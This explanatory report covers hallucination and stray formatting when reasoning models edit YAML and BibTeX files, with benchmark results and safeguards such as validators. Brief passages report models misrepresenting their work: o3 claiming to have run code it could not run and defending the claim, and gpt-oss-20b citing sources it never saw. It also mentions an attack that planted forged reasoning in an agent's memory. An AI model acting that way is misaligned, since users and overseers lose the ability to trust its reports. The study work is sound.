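# Hallucination and unwanted formatting when reasoning models edit structured files, and safeguards beyond prompting

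## How a reasoning model edits a structured file, and how the edit can fail

A structured file is a text file whose layout follows fixed rules so that a program can read it. Examples include JSON and YAML files for software settings, CSV files for exchanging spreadsheet tables, and BibTeX files for academic references. Many people now use reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, to edit such files.

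These models make two kinds of error that matter for files. One is hallucination, in which the model generates content that neither the supplied material nor the facts support, such as a setting that the software does not have or a wrong publication year. The other is format contamination, in which the output includes text, markup or fields that the format does not allow, such as a friendly sentence above the first line. A person reading the output skips the extra sentence and may notice the wrong year, but a program typically stops with an error at the sentence and accepts the year.

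### A conflict in a three-line file

GitKraken, which makes tools for the version-control program Git, tests language models on Git work with a benchmark of 204 cases in 17 categories, described in *Introducing GitBench*. One case, *Multi-line hunk*, uses a file named config.yaml that sets a server's port and host address. On one branch, or parallel version of the project, the port has changed from 8080 to 443. On the main branch, the host address has changed from localhost to 0.0.0.0. The test then copies the port change onto the main branch. Because the two changes touch neighbouring lines, Git stops and reports a conflict.

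The prompt describes both changes and ends with the instruction "Provide ONLY the resolved file content." The right answer keeps both:

    server:
      port: 443
      host: 0.0.0.0

GitKraken put this to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 and has since followed with Fable 5.2. At the low, high, extra-high and maximum settings of reasoning effort, the model returned this:

    ```yaml
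    server:
      port: 443
      host: 0.0.0.0
    ```

(At medium effort the answer was empty.) The port and the host are right. The two lines of backticks are a code fence, which is used to mark code in Markdown, the simple markup that chat windows display. They don't belong in a YAML file, and the prompt called for only the file. GitBench still passed all four answers, so its scorer evidently removes a fence before comparing the contents, which is reasonable for a test of Git skill. But if a program saved the same answer straight to config.yaml, the server could not read its settings.

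### How the model produces the answer

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of spaces. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product with one factor per token:

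    P(answer | prompt) = P(t1 | prompt) × P(t2 | prompt, t1) × … × P(tn | prompt, t1 … tn−1)

Plain generation has no separate operation for leaving a line alone, so a model rewriting a file has to generate the unchanged lines again, and any token can differ from the original. Suppose, for illustration, that each token is correct with a probability of 0.9999 and that errors are independent. A file of 10,000 tokens then has no errors only about 37% of the time. Plain generation also doesn't require the answer to begin with the file's own text. It can begin with the file's first word, such as "server", or with a row of backticks, depending on what training has made likely after this kind of request.

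A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, token by token, just as it writes the answer. A special marker usually separates the two, and the harness, the software that gives the model tools and passes results back and forth, uses the marker to tell them apart. This separation can fail. Laguna XS 2.1, running with reasoning switched off, answered the config.yaml case with the right three lines, then a stray end-of-trace marker, then the same three lines again. Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning switched off wrote its analysis of the conflict in the answer itself, above and below the YAML. At maximum effort, it had a reasoning trace but still added a paragraph of explanation after the file. All three answers failed on GitBench.

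The code fence, however, seems to have little to do with reasoning. GitKraken lists no reasoning tokens for Fable 5's low-effort answer and 42 for its high-effort one, yet both answers have the same fence. The token counts come from the providers, and GitKraken does not recompute them. Four answers from one model are also too few to establish a rate.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that finds a common pattern in reasoning traces. The model defines the problem, breaks it into parts, reworks them over several cycles, and settles on an answer. The survey also reports that reflection within a trace mostly confirms the answer the model already had and rarely changes it, which matters to anyone who relies on a model to check its own edit. If the model writes in its trace that it is double-checking a port number, that sentence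 is only more generated text, and no program has compared the number with the file.

Models learn to reason at length largely through reinforcement learning on final answers. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program rewards each attempt whose answer matches the known solution or passes tests. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out good reasoning for every problem, because reasoning that tends to end in right answers becomes more likely along with the answers. Hu and colleagues recount that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model from 2025, found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and left the model with unstructured formats and a mixture of languages. Training on worked examples first fixed these problems, and the combination became standard. Researchers still disagree about whether the reinforcement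 stage adds new abilities or mainly raises the odds of answers that the underlying model could already produce.

The reward may not measure formatting that matters in file editing. If the checking program removes a code fence before it compares the answer, fenced and bare answers get the same reward, so this part of training does not discourage the fence.

### Four ways to change the file

A model that has settled on port 443 still has to get it into the file. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff*, define an edit format as a pair of functions. Diff takes the old file C and the new file C′ and returns a description of the change; Patch applies a description to the old file. The pair must satisfy

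    Patch(C, Diff(C, C′)) = C′

so that a correct description always reproduces the new file exactly. When a model generates the description, nothing guarantees that it is the correct one, and each format goes wrong in its own way.

A model can describe its edit by writing out the whole new file, as in the GitBench case. *Editing format*, part of the documentation for the open-source coding assistant Aider, calls this the easiest format for a model to use, though it uses many tokens and limits how large the file can be. It also leaves the most room for over-editing, which means changing more of the file than the request requires.

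*Replacing a quoted passage.* The model quotes the old text, `port: 8080`, and supplies the new text, `port: 443`. The harness finds the old text and replaces it with the new. If the quotation matches nothing, or matches two places because the file describes two servers, the harness can refuse the edit, which makes the error visible. When an exact match fails, some tools, including the one Cheng and colleagues built, allow differences in spaces and blank lines. This needs care in YAML, where indentation determines structure.

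*Sending a patch.* The traditional form, the unified diff, marks deleted lines with a minus and added lines with a plus, under a header of line numbers:

    @@ -1,3 +1,3 @@
     server:
    -  port: 8080
    +  port: 443
       host: 0.0.0.0

The header states that the change covers three lines from line 1, before and after. Models are bad at generating these numbers precisely. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open coding model, on each format in turn and measured how often its first attempt at a code edit was right, averaged over five test sets. Accuracy was 57.1% with full rewriting and 33.2% with unified diffs. Numbering the input lines raised the unified diff result only to 37.7%, but locating the change by its surrounding text instead of line numbers raised it to 54.4%. The researchers attributed the unified diffs' poor result to the difficulty of generating line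 numbers and offsets. To cope better with malformed output, their patch tool skipped the usual consistency check and relied on the line numbers alone. These results are for program code and a model far smaller than Fable 5, so the size of the gap may not carry over. Locating a change by its text probably still helps, because the model doesn't have to count lines.

A model can edit the file by writing a short script that loads it with a YAML library, sets `config["server"]["port"] = 443`, and saves the result. The library generates the syntax, which prevents stray Markdown code fences and missing colons. The script can still set the wrong field or delete content that the user didn't ask to change. For example, the YAML 1.2 specification treats comments as a presentation detail, and a library that discards them on loading will save the file without them.

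### Does it parse, does it satisfy the schema, is it right?

However the model delivers the edit, the resulting file can be tested in three separate ways. A file parses if a program can turn its text into data under the rules of the format. It satisfies a schema if the data follow the schema's formal statement of which fields a file may contain and which values they may take. It is right if the data are what the request called for. Four versions of config.yaml show how a file can pass one test and fail another.

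The clean version is real. GitKraken also ran its cases in a mode that asked for a JSON object with the file's text in a field named `resolved_content`, and there Fable 5 returned the three lines without a fence at low, medium, extra-high and maximum effort. The fenced version is the real answer shown above. The version with an invented key is constructed, and imagines a model that takes the prompt's mention of HTTPS as a reason to add a setting:

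    server:
      port: 443
      host: 0.0.0.0
      protocol: https

The version with the wrong port is real again. GPT-5.4 nano, at low reasoning effort, kept the new host and lost the new port:

    server:
      port: 8080
      host: 0.0.0.0

GitBench has no schema for config.yaml, so the comparison needs a constructed one. In this schema, the file has one top-level field, `server`, which contains exactly two fields: `port` (an integer from 1 to 65535) and `host` (a string).

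| Version | Parses? | Satisfies the schema? | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | yes | yes | yes |
| Fenced | no | no data to test | only after removal of the fence |
| Invented key (constructed) | yes | no | no |
| Wrong port | yes | yes | no |

A parser stops at the first character of the fenced version, a backtick. The YAML specification reserves the backtick for future use and gives an unquoted value that starts with one as an example of an error. Gemini 3.5 Flash made another error that a parser would catch in GitKraken's *Multi-line hunk* case for an ordinary merge, which uses the same file, when it left out the colon after `server`. The old settings survive such errors if the program parses the new text before overwriting them.

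The parser accepts the invented key because YAML allows any key. The server software may then refuse to start or may ignore the field. Gemma 4 31B made a more damaging error in the merge case, where it turned the key `host` into "hostBCBShost". That file also parses, but it no longer has a host, and software that falls back on a default would start with an address that nobody chose. Losing the spaces before `port` and `host` has a similar effect, because the file still parses, but as an empty `server` with two unrelated fields beside it. The constructed schema rejects all three errors.

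It cannot reject port 8080, because 8080 is a valid port. The server starts and listens on the same port as before, and no error message shows that the requested change is missing. Imposing a schema on the whole answer does not help either. GitBench's JSON mode constrains the wrapper but not the text inside it. In that mode, Trinity Mini at high effort returned the original file with both changes missing. In the merge case, GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning left the host at localhost both with and without the JSON wrapper.

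Such an error can be found only by comparing the edited file with the request, the old file or a known answer. Even then, a score for textual similarity can rank a wrong edit above a right one. GitKraken's *Benchmark Design* describes such a score with a pass mark that is typically 80–90%, while the README in GitKraken's *GitBench* gives a default of 50%. On the raw text of this file, the right answer inside a code fence scores about 85% and the unfenced answer with the wrong port about 90%, because the fence adds a dozen characters and the wrong port changes only a few. The actual verdicts on this case are stricter and fail the wrong port. But GitKraken had the expected answer to compare against, which a person who asks a model for an edit usually lacks.

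Safeguards against these errors can be applied at four points. The prompt writer can request only the file itself and name the fields it may contain. During decoding, when the model picks each token, software can rule out tokens that would break a grammar or a schema, which is called constrained decoding. After the model produces its output, an ordinary program called a validator can check it against stated rules and reject it if it breaks them. Whoever sets the task can also make it smaller, so that the model supplies only the number 443 and other software inserts it into the file.

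## Graph puzzles and factual questions: do reasoning models invent more?

When a model edits a file, the correct detail is often in the file or the prompt, where a program can look it up. When the model fills in a value from memory, such as the year missing from a bibliography entry, the correct detail is in neither. Researchers have measured hallucination in both situations, and some have concluded that reasoning makes it worse. The measurements support that conclusion for some models and contradict it for others, and the results depend a lot on how readily a model answers when it lacks the information.

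### Edges missing from the prompt

In a graph colouring puzzle, lines called edges join some pairs of points called vertices, and the solver must give every vertex one of a fixed number of colours so that no two joined vertices share a colour. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) tested six reasoning models on such puzzles: OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta, and DeepSeek-R1. Every prompt listed all the edges. The vertices were either numbered or presented as people who did not want to wear the same colour shirt as a friend, with friendships as the edges.

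One of the sample prompts has eight people, Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave, Ethan, Fran, George and Heather, with 21 friendships and four colours of shirt. It has a solution:

- red: Alice, Carol, Ethan
- green: Fran, Heather
- blue: Bob, George
- yellow: Dave

Now take Bob, Carol, Dave, Fran and Heather. Five people form ten pairs, and the prompt lists nine of those pairs as friends. The tenth pair is Fran and Heather, which is why both can wear green. If a model adds that one friendship in its reasoning trace, all five people are friends with one another and need five colours. The model then answers that the puzzle is impossible, and its deduction is valid for a graph that nobody gave it. (Fran and Heather were in fact among the pairs that the models most often joined by mistake.)

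The main test used 500 graphs with eight vertices and four colours, 306 of them solvable. Each model saw each graph five times in each version, giving 2,500 answers per version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was wrong on more than 10% of the solvable puzzles with numbers and more than 20% of those with friends. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors with numbers, and two and five errors respectively with friends. On much simpler puzzles with four vertices, no model was wrong more than about 2% of the time. For almost every model, most errors on the larger graphs were claims that a solvable puzzle was impossible, which is the error an extra edge would cause.

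To test whether invented edges caused the wrong "impossible" answers, the researchers searched the reasoning traces for edges that were not in the prompt. Where the provider hid the trace, they searched the explanation given with the answer, if it was detailed enough. They then counted how many of the wrong answers would have been right if the invented edges had existed. Invented edges could account for 15 of 16 of these errors for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the friends version and 33 of 39 for DeepSeek-R1 in the numbers version, but only 17 of 143 for Grok 3 Mini at low effort in the numbers version.

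An invented edge in a trace doesn't prove that the edge led to the answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg also ran a test that needed no traces. They generated 400 solvable graphs with 20 to 23 edges, and another 400 with the same numbers of edges in which adding the missing edge between vertices 6 and 7 would make the puzzle impossible. The models generally invented that edge most often. Almost all the models made more errors on the second set. Those graphs might be harder to solve, but a separate check on o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 counts against this explanation. With the number of edges held fixed, both models made fewer errors on the graphs that are harder to colour without backtracking.

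The bias toward the last vertices also appeared in larger puzzles, where the most common invented edge joined vertices 10 and 11 in a set numbered from 0 to 11. The researchers suggest that models more easily confuse items late in a sequence, and that they may fail to distinguish the prompt from their own output. Neither explanation has been tested directly. If the same confusion affects long files, it would matter most for runs of similar records, such as consecutive ledger entries.

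The study included no conventional models, so its results do not show that reasoning increases invention. In earlier work with the same kind of puzzle, the same two researchers found that o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did much better than conventional models such as GPT-4o. o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini also made far fewer errors at higher reasoning effort. When the prompt contained all the facts, more reasoning went with fewer wrong answers. A short program can also detect many of the remaining errors by checking each edge the model relies on against the list of 21 edges.

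### Answering more questions

Factual questions without source material come with no such list. In April 2025 OpenAI published results for three of its reasoning models on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for the newer o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

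The figures partly support this, if both rates are shares of all the questions, as they appear to be. In that case, o1 answered 63% of the questions and o3 answered 92%, with o3 giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions. But o3 was also wrong more often when it did answer, about 36% of the time against 25% for o1, perhaps because the questions o1 left unanswered were harder. OpenAI wrote that the cause needed more research. All three are reasoning models and differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

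Models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how willing they are to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares o4-mini with its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. Ranking by accuracy alone would put the older model first.

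### A longer trace and a confident wrong date

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied the amount of reasoning within each model, so differences between models don't affect the comparison. The September 2025 study, as revised in 2026, covers 14 models, none of which could search for information. Most of the models were told to answer only when sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know".

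One question was what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence. The correct answer is 1993. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, listed 2011, 2012 and 2014 as possibilities, wrote that it was uncertain, and declined to answer. At high effort, it tried 2008 and 2004 before writing that the award came "maybe in 2005". It kept returning to that year, writing that his CV might list the fellowship under 2005 and later that it recalled seeing his name in the 2005 list on the society's website, though it had access to neither. It finally wrote "I'm fairly sure it's 2005" and gave that answer.

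The share of SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly was about 25 percentage points higher at high reasoning effort than at low, and 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3-mini also gave more wrong answers with longer reasoning. Grok-3 mini and one of the smaller DeepSeek models gave fewer, mostly because they declined more often.

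Zhao and colleagues also report that the eventual wrong answer first appeared, on average, 17% of the way through the trace at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. They read this as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for an existing belief. However, the high-effort traces had more than eight times as many tokens, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens than at low effort. The amount of text after it also grew, which gave the model more room to repeat the answer and add support.

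The researchers also give a mathematical reason why longer reasoning cannot supply a missing fact. Call the question c, the right answer A, the trained model M, the text that the model generates T, and its final answer R. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing narrows down another. Without outside sources, everything in T comes from the model, and R comes from T, so

    I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

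The final answer cannot carry more information about the truth than the model contained at the start. If there are m equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy:

    P(R ≠ A | c) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M | c) + log 2) / log m

For a birthday that the model knows nothing about, m is 365 and the information is zero, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time, however long it reasons. (The bound is loose, since a blind guess fails 99.7% of the time.) It counts declining as a failure, so it doesn't predict how many wrong answers a model gives. That number depends on a second quantity:

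    P(wrong answer) = P(model answers) × P(wrong | model answers)

If longer reasoning raises the first factor without changing accuracy, hallucinations must increase. The researchers leave open why it raises the first factor in some models and lowers it in others.

The bound also does not apply to facts that the model has stored but cannot retrieve immediately. The same study compared a small amount of reasoning with none and found that some reasoning often helps a great deal with such facts. The SimpleQA results were as follows.

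| Model | Wrong without reasoning | Wrong with reasoning | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.5% | 14.9% | 20.1% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.4% | 40.6% | 15.0% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 30.0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.6% | 33.1% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1% | 48.1% | 12.6% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.5% | 46.3% | 23.0% | 25.9% |

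Four of the six models gave fewer wrong answers with reasoning. GPT-5 doubled its share of right answers, which suggests better recall. The two Qwen models gained no right answers and only declined more questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more wrong answers with reasoning, having declined 58% of the questions without it. These results do not support a general claim that reasoning models invent more facts, but they are consistent with the narrower finding that reasoning beyond a modest amount often adds wrong answers.

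The effect of more reasoning also depends on whether the model can look things up. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini difficult research questions with and without a search tool. With the tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. A model that has to supply a missing publication year is also working without search unless the harness lets it look the paper up.

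### Questions about things that do not exist

Another way to measure invention is to ask questions that have no true answer. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 62,000 plausible names, such as "Delta Air train crash", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only names that do not occur in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models whether each named thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. They counted any response that did not abstain as a hallucination.

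For a sample of invented technical terms, the hallucination rates included these:

| Model | Does it exist? | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
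| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6% | 10.9% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than others, and gpt-oss-20b and the DeepSeek model have much higher rates than Llama or Qwen on most questions. But Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, does worst throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Heyman and Zylberberg tested as a reasoning model, is in a separate group of proprietary models here and does better than gpt-oss-20b at low effort on three of the four questions. The models also differ in size, training data and maker, and those that abstain most on invented names tend to abstain more on real ones too.

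Most models recognised an invented name when asked whether it existed, but described it when the question implied that it did. Instructions for editing a file often carry the same kind of implication. For example, a request to update the timeout setting implies that the file has one.

More reasoning lowered the rate for gpt-oss-20b, whose wrong answers rose with more reasoning in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Jung and Gonen compared low effort with medium, while Zhao and colleagues compared low with high. Jung and Gonen also counted only responses that reached a final answer, and at medium effort the model often ran out of tokens first, so their figures may omit the cases in which it reasoned longest. The model also behaved differently at low effort in the two studies. Zhao and colleagues told it to answer only when sure, and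 at low effort it declined many questions that it got wrong at high effort. On PhantomBench it already answered more than half of the questions about meaning, date and place at low effort, which left more room for improvement. Jung and Gonen suggest that reasoning tokens help a model retrieve what it knows. That may be right, but their evidence on effort comes from this one model.

### A test for the trade-off

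Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, asked what it would take to show that better reasoning comes at the expense of factual accuracy. Their survey, from October 2026, draws on 312 papers and company reports. It sets out a matched test, in which a single change to a model must improve its reasoning and make it less reliable about facts. Write ΔR for the change in a reasoning score and ΔF for the change in a factual reliability score, with higher values better for both. The trade-off is present if

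    ΔR > δR and ΔF < −δF

where δR and δF are the smallest differences that matter, fixed in advance. Everything else has to stay the same, including the questions and the graders. A comparison of effort levels must use one trained model, and a comparison of training methods must start from one base model.

Suppose a laboratory sets both margins at 2 points and raises one model's effort from low to high. Puzzle accuracy rises by 10 points and factual reliability falls by 5. The model would pass the test if both changes still exceeded the margins after accounting for statistical uncertainty.

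Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources against this standard, and none established the effect, even without the requirements for thresholds and for reporting uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues' work on longer reasoning comes close because it holds the model fixed, but it measures how many tokens a model uses and does not score reasoning ability separately. Other comparisons change too much at once. In one set of 12 paired systems, all four that combined worked examples with reinforcement learning improved on two factual tests, while the three trained by reinforcement learning alone got worse on one of those tests. This suggests the training recipe matters, but the data, rewards and optimisation method varied together.

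According to the survey, its result concerns how researchers designed and reported their studies, and the trade-off may still exist. Applying the test also requires defining factual reliability. On PersonQA, the newer model, o3, beat o1 by 12 percentage points if reliability means the share of right answers. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, o3 scores 26 and o1 scores 31.

### Three proposed causes

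The best-supported explanation is that training and evaluation reward guessing. Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing earns p on average and declining earns zero, so it always pays to guess. If a wrong answer costs k points, guessing pays only when

    p − k(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > k / (1 + k)

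With k equal to 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. OpenAI argues that most benchmarks use the first kind of scoring, which gives developers a reason to build models that guess. Reinforcement learning on final answers can have the same effect if it gives no credit for declining. Yu and colleagues find several studies consistent with this explanation, but no experiment that trains copies of one model and varies only the reward. The explanation fits o3 and o4-mini well but fits the graph puzzles less well, because the true edges were in the prompt and the model had no need to guess them.

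A second proposal is that a model makes a wrong claim early, then repeats and elaborates it until it looks established. The trace about the 2005 fellowship fits this proposal, as does the finding in the survey by Hu and colleagues that reflection mostly confirms an answer the model already has. But nobody altered the fellowship trace to see whether the answer would change, so the model may have repeated 2005 because it already favored that answer. Yu and colleagues rate the evidence that unchecked claims accumulate as limited or mixed. An attack showed directly that a model can reuse a false claim, but in that case researchers had planted forged reasoning in an agent's memory. Longer traces also give a model more chances to correct itself, and Heyman and Zylberberg noticed a considerable number of responses in which a model invented an edge and later withdrew it.

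The third proposal concerns reasoning lost between answers in a conversation. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, tested a pre-release version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it sometimes claimed to have run code that it had no means of running, and defended the claim when users questioned it. One possible reason is that the system dropped the model's reasoning trace from the conversation after each answer, so when a user asked how the model had reached a result, it generated a plausible account without a record of its reasoning. This cannot explain the invented edges or the wrong date, because each arose within a single answer. But it matters when a user asks a model, one message after an edit, why it changed a particular entry. The harness's log of tool calls is better evidence of what happened than the model's reply.

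### Results for models of late 2026

Most of the models in these studies have successors, whose results show progress but still depend on abstention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. The improvement was greatest at very low reasoning settings. Because the test consists of cases that earlier models got wrong, it may favour a newer model, and its error rates do not describe ordinary use. Fortune (2026) quoted Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who found that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

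*AA-Omniscience*, an independent benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests factual recall across several professional fields. Its main index runs from −100 to 100. It rises for each right answer, falls equally for each wrong one and does not change when the model declines a question. In standings from late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but an index score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate.

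More effort made little difference at the top of the range. In slightly earlier standings from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at extra-high. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model without reasoning, had the lowest hallucination rate in those standings, at 1%. A model that small can answer few of the questions correctly, so it almost certainly achieved this rate by declining nearly all of them.

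## Bibliography files: valid entries that describe the wrong paper

Bibliographies are a good place to study wrong details in valid files, because a database somewhere holds the right answer for almost every entry. Researchers who write in LaTeX, a typesetting system common in the sciences, usually keep their references in BibTeX files. Each entry has a type, a key and a list of named fields:

    @inproceedings{mcauley2012,
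      author    = {Julian McAuley and Jure Leskovec},
      title     = {Learning to Discover Social Circles in Ego Networks},
      booktitle = {Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems 25},
      year      = {2012},
      pages     = {539--547}
    }

The type, `inproceedings`, marks a conference paper. The key, `mcauley2012`, is an arbitrary label that a writer uses to cite the entry. BibTeX formats the fields into a reference without checking them against the paper. Google's Gemini 3 Flash generated the field values above, and all are correct except the pages, which should be 548–556. The entry still parses and would satisfy any schema that requires a page range.

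An entry can also parse correctly but be wrong as a whole, because it describes a different paper from the one the user wanted. This is a misidentification, a hallucination in which the model mistakes one record, field or entity for another and acts on the mistake.

### Three models with web search

Most earlier studies of invented references tested models that could not search the web. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with each provider's search tool switched on. The April 2026 study used 931 papers from artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. The papers fell into three groups: highly cited ones from 2010–2022, rarely cited ones from 2015–2025, and recent ones from 2025–2026, nearly all published after the models' training cutoffs.

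Each model was given a paper's title and first author and asked once for its BibTeX entry, which produced 2,793 entries in total. A program compared nine fields of each entry with values from bibliographic databases. It accepted a value that matched any published version of the paper, since a preprint and the journal article can differ in year and pages. A smaller Gemini model then sorted most of the wrong values by kind of error.

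The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. An entry has about eight fields that apply to it, so if errors fell independently, the share of perfect entries would be only

    0.836^8 ≈ 0.24

The real share is twice as high because errors cluster in the same entries. The percentage of correct values varied by field and by group of papers:

| Field | All papers | Highly cited | Rarely cited | Recent |
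|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry type | 91.1 | 99.4 | 92.0 | 72.4 |
| Author | 91.1 | 97.3 | 90.4 | 79.8 |
| Year | 88.3 | 98.7 | 88.3 | 67.0 |
| Journal or conference | 87.6 | 97.4 | 88.0 | 67.0 |
| Volume | 83.3 | 89.8 | 82.5 | 57.2 |
| Title | 80.6 | 90.6 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Pages | 77.5 | 93.2 | 74.9 | 41.4 |
| DOI | 75.5 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 52.2 |
| Issue number | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.5 | 59.3 |
| All fields | 83.6 | 92.7 | 82.0 | 65.0 |

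(A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code for a publication.)

Most of these errors are omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the fields, got 3.5% partly right, invented 1.8%, and took 1.0% from some other source. The title score looks low for a detail that was in the prompt mostly because of small differences in formatting.

The author score, on the other hand, is too high because it requires only the first author's surname, which the prompt also supplied. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every author's surname to match, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points to 79.6%. The share of perfect entries would presumably fall too.

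Later work suggests that models are especially prone to getting co-authors wrong. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Any real paper counted, whether or not it suited the passage. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, but Opus 4.6 listed the authors correctly for 78.7% of those papers and Sonnet 4.5 for only 28.7%. Across all the models, the typical error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors, which the surname test would not catch.

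Opus 4.6 got every field right in 54.6% of its responses, the highest share, and GPT-5.5 did so in 48.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest share of references to nonexistent papers, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it did answer, the share was 21.3%. As with the factual questions, a low error rate can come mainly from declining to answer.

### The fall from famous to recent papers

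Rao and Callison-Burch found that a paper's age and fame affected accuracy more than its subject or the choice of model. Claude's field accuracy fell from 93.4% for highly cited papers to 54.7% for recent ones, and GPT-5's fell from 91.7% to 56.9%. Gemini's fell less, from 93.1% to 83.4%, but it still produced a perfect entry for only 39.3% of the recent papers, compared with 28.8% for Claude and 23.0% for GPT-5.

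All three models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so their errors did not come from a lack of searching. GPT-5 retrieved a median of 50 sources per entry, and Gemini retrieved 8. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they search, and often find the right paper but reconstruct its details instead of copying them.

That is plausible, but the researchers could not observe it, because the providers' search tools do not show whether a value came from a web page or from memory. There is also less information online about new papers. Accuracy on AI papers was lower for 2026 than for 2025 in all three models, including GPT-5, whose knowledge cutoff was before both years. The researchers attribute this drop to search engines not having indexed the newest papers yet.

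### A substituted paper and a shifted page range

Rao and Callison-Burch describe two ways an entry can fail. One is a single wrong field, as in the entry for a paper by McAuley and Leskovec. Gemini gave a page range of the right length, nine pages, but the range ends just before the paper begins. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the model had retained the paper's length but not its position in the volume.

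The other is the substitution of a whole entry. One prompt named a medical paper whose first author is Yamashita, and GPT-5 returned this:

| Field | Requested paper | GPT-5's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Impact of relapse site on oncological outcomes after radical nephroureterectomy | Clinical implications of intravesical recurrence after radical nephroureterectomy |
| Journal | Journal of Clinical Oncology | International Journal of Urology |
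| Volume and issue | 34 (2_suppl) | 23 (5) |
| Pages | 426 | 378–384 |
| DOI | 10.1200/jco.2016.34.2_suppl.426 | 10.1111/iju.13054 |

GPT-5's entry describes the wrong paper, a real one with the same first author, disease and year as the one requested. A reader who checked the DOI would find a genuine article. But the prompt included the correct title, so a program could have caught the error by comparing that title with the one in the entry.

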